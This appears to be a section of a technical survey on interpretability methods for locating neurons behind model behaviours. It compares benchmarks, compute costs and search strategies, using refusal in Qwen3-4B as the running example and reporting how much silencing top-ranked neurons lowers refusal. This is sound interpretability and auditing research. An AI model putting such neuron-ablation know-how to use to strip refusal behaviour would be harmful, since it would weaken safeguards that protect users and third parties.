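The second half of MIB covers finding where a model keeps one piece of information. Researchers first write a simple algorithm that the model might be using, then test whether changing one variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the model.

For addition, the variable is the carried 1. The model gets "17 + 25", but the part thought to hold the carry is set to its value from "30 + 47", which has no carry. If that part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

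Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions so that these predictions hold. A second method trains a mask to select among the vector's ordinary coordinates, and a third trains the same kind of mask on the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table shows averages over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B. Its last column gives the better result from the only team that entered this part of the shared task.

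| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector | Shared task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (colour questions) | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 | 81 |
| Letter of the right answer (colour questions) | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 | 95 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 | 84 |
| Carried 1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 | 53 |

DAS beat the other original methods on all four variables, as expected, since only DAS learns its directions from the swaps. Comparing coordinates with SAE latents is fairer because both use a trained mask. SAE latents did worse than coordinates on all four variables here, and the two were about equal on Gemma's addition task, where every method was close to chance. This is evidence against SAE latents as a way to find known concepts, but it doesn't show that feed-forward neurons would do well, because these coordinates belong to the residual stream.

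These models may not represent the carried 1 at all, or may not represent it as a straight direction. The shared-task team allowed for the second possibility by adding nonlinear functions during training, which improved the results for cities but not for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method is flexible enough to learn a concept the model doesn't use, the same problem Hewitt and Liang found in large probes. High scores on this test therefore need a control before they count as evidence about the model.

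### Planting the answer

Agreement between a new neuron ranking and an established method doesn't show that either is right. A better test puts the information in a known place first, then checks whether the method finds it. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this with feed-forward neurons measured after the nonlinearity, so their results apply directly to neuron rankings.

They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose 0.1% or 1% of the neurons at random and trained only the down-projection columns of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. Every sentence got its own copy of the model. The researchers then asked five methods to find the chosen neurons:

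- Activations ranks neurons by how active they are on the text.
- Zero-Out silences one neuron at a time.
- IG is the method that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete each learn a mask over all the neurons together.

All five methods did far better than chance. Hard Concrete did particularly well, finding more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models when the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method was allowed to select 0.5%. Methods generally did better when the planted set was smaller. Chang and colleagues suggest that the information was more concentrated in smaller sets, and note that some neurons in the larger sets may never have contributed to the memory.

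Planted information may be easier to find than information from ordinary training, so for their second benchmark the researchers collected texts that the models had already memorised, such as quotations, addresses and web links. Each method ranked the neurons for one text. The researchers then silenced the top-ranked neurons and measured accuracy on that text and on the other memorised texts. The table shows the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, when they silenced 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

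| Method | GPT-2 XL: target | GPT-2 XL: other texts | Pythia-6.9B: target | Pythia-6.9B: other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| IG | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Half a percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons is still about 1,500 for a single text, and silencing them left much of the text intact.

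IG did the least damage to other texts, but it also removed less of the target, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar effects on the target. On Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete used only 0.1% of the neurons to lower accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts. IG used 0.5% to lower accuracy by 32.3 and 4.9 points, so the two are about equally precise by this comparison. On the smaller Pythia-2.8B, IG was more precise. It lowered accuracy by 30.3 points on the target and 2.1 on other texts, compared with 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

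The learned masks came out ahead on both benchmarks, which supports Chang and colleagues' claim that the two rank the methods consistently. The claim holds less well for the lower-ranked methods. On Pythia, with 0.1% of the neurons planted, Activations found more of the right neurons than IG, but IG did better at deleting natural memories. The planted benchmark also has no equivalent of the other texts, so it can't measure side effects.

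Zero-Out measures each neuron's effect exactly, but it performed worse than the masks on both benchmarks and worse than IG on Pythia-2.8B. This supports the second explanation for the weak results of exact edge patching, which is that the effects of individual units poorly predict their combined effect.

Even the best lists weren't specific to one text. Silencing the neurons for one address also damaged other addresses, and the neurons for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in the same way. The methods may have been imprecise, or the model may store related texts in shared neurons, and neither benchmark can show which. The researchers also didn't test attribution patching with a counterfactual prompt, so there is no planted-answer result for the gradient method closest to perturbation probing.

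### Planting personal data in single weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted known answers on a larger scale to test unlearning, which means removing information from a trained model. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, PANORAMA, and split them into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept. They then trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on texts about these people. Data about each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the model, while ordinary text could change any weight.

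The researchers then ran three unlearning methods and checked whether each had changed the planted weights more than the other weights. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best method had an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method given information about their location scored 0.915, but the first method suppressed the addresses almost as well. As with Hase and colleagues' edits, changing an answer is poor evidence of having found where the model stored it.

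The difference appeared when the researchers briefly trained the models on other people's data and asked again for the forgotten addresses. Models revealed the fewest addresses when the removal method had used the known locations. For phone and driving licence numbers, however, the best ordinary method withstood the retraining just as well, so lasting removal doesn't always require knowing the precise location.

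These scores don't carry over to neuron rankings. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights at random, so nearly every neuron has some of them, and there is no short list of neurons to find.

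## Spending a limited budget: what each method costs and how to combine them

No method did best on every test, and the methods make different mistakes, so a researcher will usually want to combine several. How much to use each one depends on how much of the budget it takes.

### The bill for one behaviour

Suppose an auditor wants to rank all 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B for refusal, using 16 contrast pairs.

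| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching every neuron | 5,603,328 | 0 | – |
| Pruning neurons one at a time, as ACDC does with edges | 5,603,328 | 0 | the tests must run in order |
| Attribution patching | 32 | 16 | about three times the memory |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | about 320 | about 320 | about three times the memory |
| Perturbation probing | 32, plus about 150 to confirm | 0 | – |
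| Probe | one per labelled example | 0 | usually thousands of labels |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so integrated gradients (IG) takes about 15 times as much as attribution patching. Both take negligible compute compared with patching every neuron.

A GPU can process many short prompts at once, so 5.6 million passes would take about 6 to 14 hours on one GPU at the speed that Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured on Gemma-2-9B (53 to 125 seconds for a layer of 14,336 neurons). Qwen3-4B is less than half the size of that model, so it would probably take less time, though longer prompts would take more. Someone studying one behaviour in a small model could therefore run the exact test overnight.

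Exact testing becomes impractical when you test neurons at individual tokens or in combination. Patching each neuron separately at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 100 times as many passes. Qwen3-4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons, and patching every pair on 16 prompts would take more than a century at the same speed.

The table assumes that IG moves all the neurons along one path together. Zhang and Wang used a version that moves one attention head at a time, and they estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Their curvature correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. They left exact patching out of that comparison, although it needs only one forward pass per head and prompt, which is less computation than either method needs. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang timed exact patching and the curvature correction on Qwen3-8B, one curvature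 calculation took as long as about 15 exact patches, though they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the curvature calculations one at a time.

Memory is not a serious constraint for a model as small as Qwen3-4B. Its weights take up about 8 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, and three times that fits on one large GPU. Liu and colleagues ran their whole procedure on a 4-billion-parameter model in under ten minutes on a single A100. Developers routinely train models with 16-bit backward passes, although Liu and colleagues write that gradient methods require 32-bit precision.

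Training a probe on 2,000 prompts labelled by whether the model refuses requires first generating and judging a reply to each prompt. At 60 tokens per reply, the model has to generate 120,000 tokens before training can start.

### The price of a dictionary

Once someone has trained a sparse autoencoder, every later search can reuse it. Google DeepMind (2024) trained the original Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, with about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk in the process. By comparison, the counterfactual activations for 16 prompts of 100 tokens on Qwen3-4B take up about one gigabyte.

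Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes over it. The 15% of that compute used for the dictionaries therefore equals roughly 36 billion forward passes through the model with 100-token prompts. Patching each of the model's 602,112 neurons on 16 prompt pairs takes 9.6 million passes, so the same compute would be enough to rank the neurons exactly for about 3,700 behaviours.

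Few people have to train their own dictionaries, because several developers publish theirs. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256, covering every layer and sublayer of Llama-3.1-8B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required about 110 petabytes of storage and training more than a trillion parameters.

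Dictionaries that span several layers are harder to scale. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* that the compute grows with the square of the number of layers in a naive implementation, though software that exploits sparsity can keep the growth roughly linear. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

The available dictionaries may not fit the model under study. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for seven Qwen models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B but not Qwen3-4B. Public transcoders for Qwen 3 also exist, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists Qwen3-4B among the models it used. The Llama Scope dictionaries, and those for all but one of the Qwen-Scope models, were trained on base models, which have not yet had the training that teaches them to refuse. McDougall and colleagues adapted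 base-model dictionaries by fine-tuning them on the chat versions' replies, which takes less compute than training new dictionaries from scratch.

Someone with a private model may have to train dictionaries from scratch. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a small training run on Llama-3.2-1B that used about 100 million tokens and took 7.9 hours on one GPU. At that speed, training a dictionary for each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers would take about 12 days. Ordinary training would save some time because it doesn't need the extra backward pass in ScopeSAE's method, but Qwen3-4B would add time because it is more than three times as large as Llama-3.2-1B.

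Liu and colleagues' table lists the compute needed for sparse autoencoders as "train SAE". That is true for a private model, but Gemma 3 already has public sparse autoencoders. With a public autoencoder, ranking latents for a chosen *F* by attribution patching takes the same number of passes as ranking neurons, plus the small amount of compute needed to run the encoder.

### Why a cheap ranking can't be exact

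Attribution patching takes about one hundred-thousandth as many passes as exact patching. A better formula might seem able to close the gap in accuracy without more passes, but adding one term to the toy network shows why none can do so reliably:

*F* = 3B + 2·min(C, 1) + 2·(D + E − D·E) + *k*·(D − E)⁴

D and E are both 1 on the original prompt and both 0 on the counterfactual, so the new term is zero on both prompts and *F* is still 7 and 0. The term's slope with respect to D is 4*k*(D − E)³, and its second derivative is 12*k*(D − E)². Both are zero whenever D and E are equal. IG moves the two neurons together, so they stay equal along the whole path and the new term never affects a gradient.

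Patching D alone sets D to 0 and leaves E at 1. The new term is then *k*·(0 − 1)⁴ = *k*, so *F* changes from 7 to 7 + *k*.

| *k* | *F* on the two prompts | Attribution patching, score for D | IG, score for D | Real fall in *F* when D is patched alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 7 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 and 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

D promotes the behaviour in the first network, has no effect on its own in the second and opposes the behaviour in the third. On both prompts, the three networks have the same outputs, gradients and second derivatives, so no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish them. Taking more steps along the joint path doesn't help either. A path on which only D changes would reveal *k*, but using a separate path for each neuron takes more computation than an exact patch.

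The same problem applies to every neuron, because the effect of patching a neuron alone depends on the value of *F* in a state where only that neuron has changed. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 such states for each pair of prompts. A method with a fixed number of passes evaluates *F* in only a few states and has to extrapolate to the rest.

This is a worst-case argument, and *k* can be arbitrarily large. It also doesn't rule out methods that analyse the weights, since *k* is visible in the formula, but exact analysis of this kind is not yet feasible for large language models. In practice, rankings that need little compute work because trained networks respond almost linearly to changes in a single neuron. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that the errors of attribution patching on Gemma-2-9B were less than 2% of the total effect, but to measure them they also had to patch every neuron in the layers they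 tested.

Liu and colleagues' requirements of "cheap" and "causal" therefore conflict if both apply to the whole ranking. They are compatible only if the researcher uses a ranking that takes little compute to choose candidates, then confirms them with exact tests. The compute needed then grows with the number of neurons the researcher wants to be certain about.

### Using exact tests to correct the rest

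An exact patch measures a neuron's real effect and shows how wrong the estimate was. If the errors have something in common, a few patches can improve the estimates for untested neurons. Guided-AP, a method by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, uses 64 of 256 patches per layer to find a median error and corrects the untested estimates with it. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only the neurons with the largest scores for the same amount of time.

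The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If the errors in a sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20. Adding 0.03 improves most of the estimates, while adding 0.20 makes most of them worse. The median did better in all nine combinations of model and task.

The sample also has to be representative. Zhang, Zheng and Wang sort the neurons by score, divide them into eight equal groups and draw the same number from each. In eight of the nine combinations, using the median error of the highest-scoring neurons instead was worse than making no correction. For sentences about John and Mary on Gemma-2-9B, the error almost doubled.

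Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task and the accuracy someone needs. The table shows what it took to bring the error down to 1% of the total effect on Gemma-2-9B.

| Task | Guided-AP: error | Guided-AP: seconds per layer | Exact patches needed without a correction | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Facts | 1.20% (missed) | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
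| Subject-verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

Guided-AP was 7.9 times as fast on the first task, but it missed the target on the second and was slower than simple checking on the third. For a target of 2%, attribution patching was accurate enough on all three tasks without any patches.

The method also worked on larger models. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, the error was still 14–18% lower than with simple checking. These experiments tested three layers per model on short, controlled prompts, so they provide little evidence about refusal or other behaviours with longer prompts.

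On Qwen3-4B with 16 prompts, Guided-AP would need 147,456 patches, or 2.6% of the number exhaustive patching would need. At the speeds measured on Gemma-2-9B, this would take 12 to 20 minutes. Guided-AP would not fix the error for neuron D, because it applies the same correction to every untested neuron and D's error is specific to that neuron.

### Errors that recur across prompts

A second version of Guided-AP estimates each unit's average effect over many prompts. It learns a separate correction for each unit from that unit's errors on earlier prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested it on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 patches on 50 groups of prompts, then applied the corrections to another 100 groups without further patching.

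On factual completion, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75% on one model and 79% on the other, although the patches covered only 13–18% of the heads. Estimating the average effects directly from the same patches gave 6 to 15 times as much error in every setting. A few measurements are therefore much more useful for correcting the estimates than for replacing them.

The corrections can also increase the error, as they did by 52% for sentences about John and Mary on Qwen2.5-7B. On subject-verb agreement, they did not clearly reduce it for either model. The researchers attribute the failure to selection bias. They patched each head only on prompts where its score was among the largest, and its error on those prompts may differ from its usual error. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. Correcting an average error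 of 0.2 by 0.5, for example, leaves an error of 0.3.

In the settings where learning the corrections helped, it saved computation only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest scores was better in every setting. Learned corrections are therefore a poor choice for someone with 16 contrast pairs, but they could suit a developer who repeats the same analysis on thousands of prompts.

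### Where to spend the passes

For a short list of neurons, correcting the small estimates is a low priority, since patching the neurons with the largest attribution scores was enough to identify the top ten almost perfectly on Gemma-2-9B. Most of the budget should go to testing the candidates. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a similar division of labour, in which gradients narrow the field and interventions follow. A reasonable budget for the refusal search on Qwen3-4B might look like this:

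| Step | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by attribution patching | 32 | 16 |
| Rank again by IG with 20 steps | 320 | 320 |
| Patch the 200 highest-ranked neurons one at a time | 3,200 | 0 |
| Patch 50 random subsets of the remaining neurons | 800 | 0 |
| Silence top neurons together in five set sizes, with random controls, on 100 new prompts | 1,000 | 0 |

The total is about a thousandth of the computation needed to patch every neuron. The two rankings take up about a sixth of that total, so the difference between 32 passes and a few hundred is a poor reason to choose one ranking method over the other. Running both is safer because, in the original toy network, attribution patching finds only B, while IG also finds C, D and E.

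The random subsets check for neurons that both rankings missed. If each subset contains half of the remaining neurons, about a quarter of the subsets contain any given pair. If D and E were among the missed neurons, patching the subsets containing both would lower *F* by 2, while patching either neuron alone would leave *F* unchanged. In a real model, the effects of thousands of other neurons would make a difference this small hard to see, though larger missed effects would be easier to detect.

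Testing on new prompts is worth the extra work because results on the original ones can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues compared their method with gradients on Qwen3-4B, silencing the ten neurons their method ranked highest lowered the refusal score by 56%. On 200 new harmful prompts, silencing ten neurons lowered it by only 1.8%. Silencing 20 lowered it by 40% and silencing 50 by 57%, so a larger set was effective on new prompts, but a claim about ten neurons based on the original prompts would have been badly wrong.

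### Choosing a sequence

The best sequence of methods depends on what the researcher wants to do with the neurons.

For a monitor, labelling varied examples is a better use of effort than running causal tests or finding a short list of neurons, neither of which a monitor needs. The examples should include some that differ in kind from the training data.

Editing a model requires the most testing, because replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt doesn't show what deleting the neuron or doubling its activation would do. A developer therefore has to make the planned edit at several strengths and read full replies. Generating and judging these replies can easily take more computation than finding the neurons. For removing memorised text, learned masks found more effective neurons than integrated gradients did, but they use too much memory for larger models.

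An auditor without a hypothesis has no *F* yet, but can start by searching a public dictionary for unexpected latents that are active on the model's own replies. The auditor can then write contrast pairs to test any hypothesis these latents lead to. After that, the search is the same as for a known behaviour.

If a model is too large for backward passes, perturbation probing can still rank its neurons. If the top-ranked neurons have no effect, the behaviour may depend on other neurons that act through later layers.

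| Situation | Sequence | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that only has to give a warning | Label replies; train a probe on all neurons or on the residual stream; test it on a different kind of prompt | labels |
| One behaviour with clean contrast pairs | Rank by attribution patching and IG; patch the top 200 neurons individually; patch random subsets of the rest; silence the best candidates together on new prompts | exact patches |
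| The same, in a small model, when the list must be exact | Patch every neuron overnight; use IG to look for backups; test sets of neurons on new prompts | exact patches |
| An edit to the model | Search as for one behaviour; make the planned edit at several strengths; read full replies; test other behaviours and ordinary text | generating and judging replies |
| An audit without a hypothesis | Look for unexpected latents in a public dictionary; write *F* and contrast pairs; search as for one behaviour | interpreting latents, or training a dictionary if none exists |
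| Average effects over thousands of similar prompts | Rank by attribution patching; measure errors on a representative sample; correct the averages; check them on new prompts | the initial measurements |
| A model too large for backward passes | Rank by perturbation probing on compressed weights; patch the top neurons individually and together; check attention if nothing happens | exact patches |
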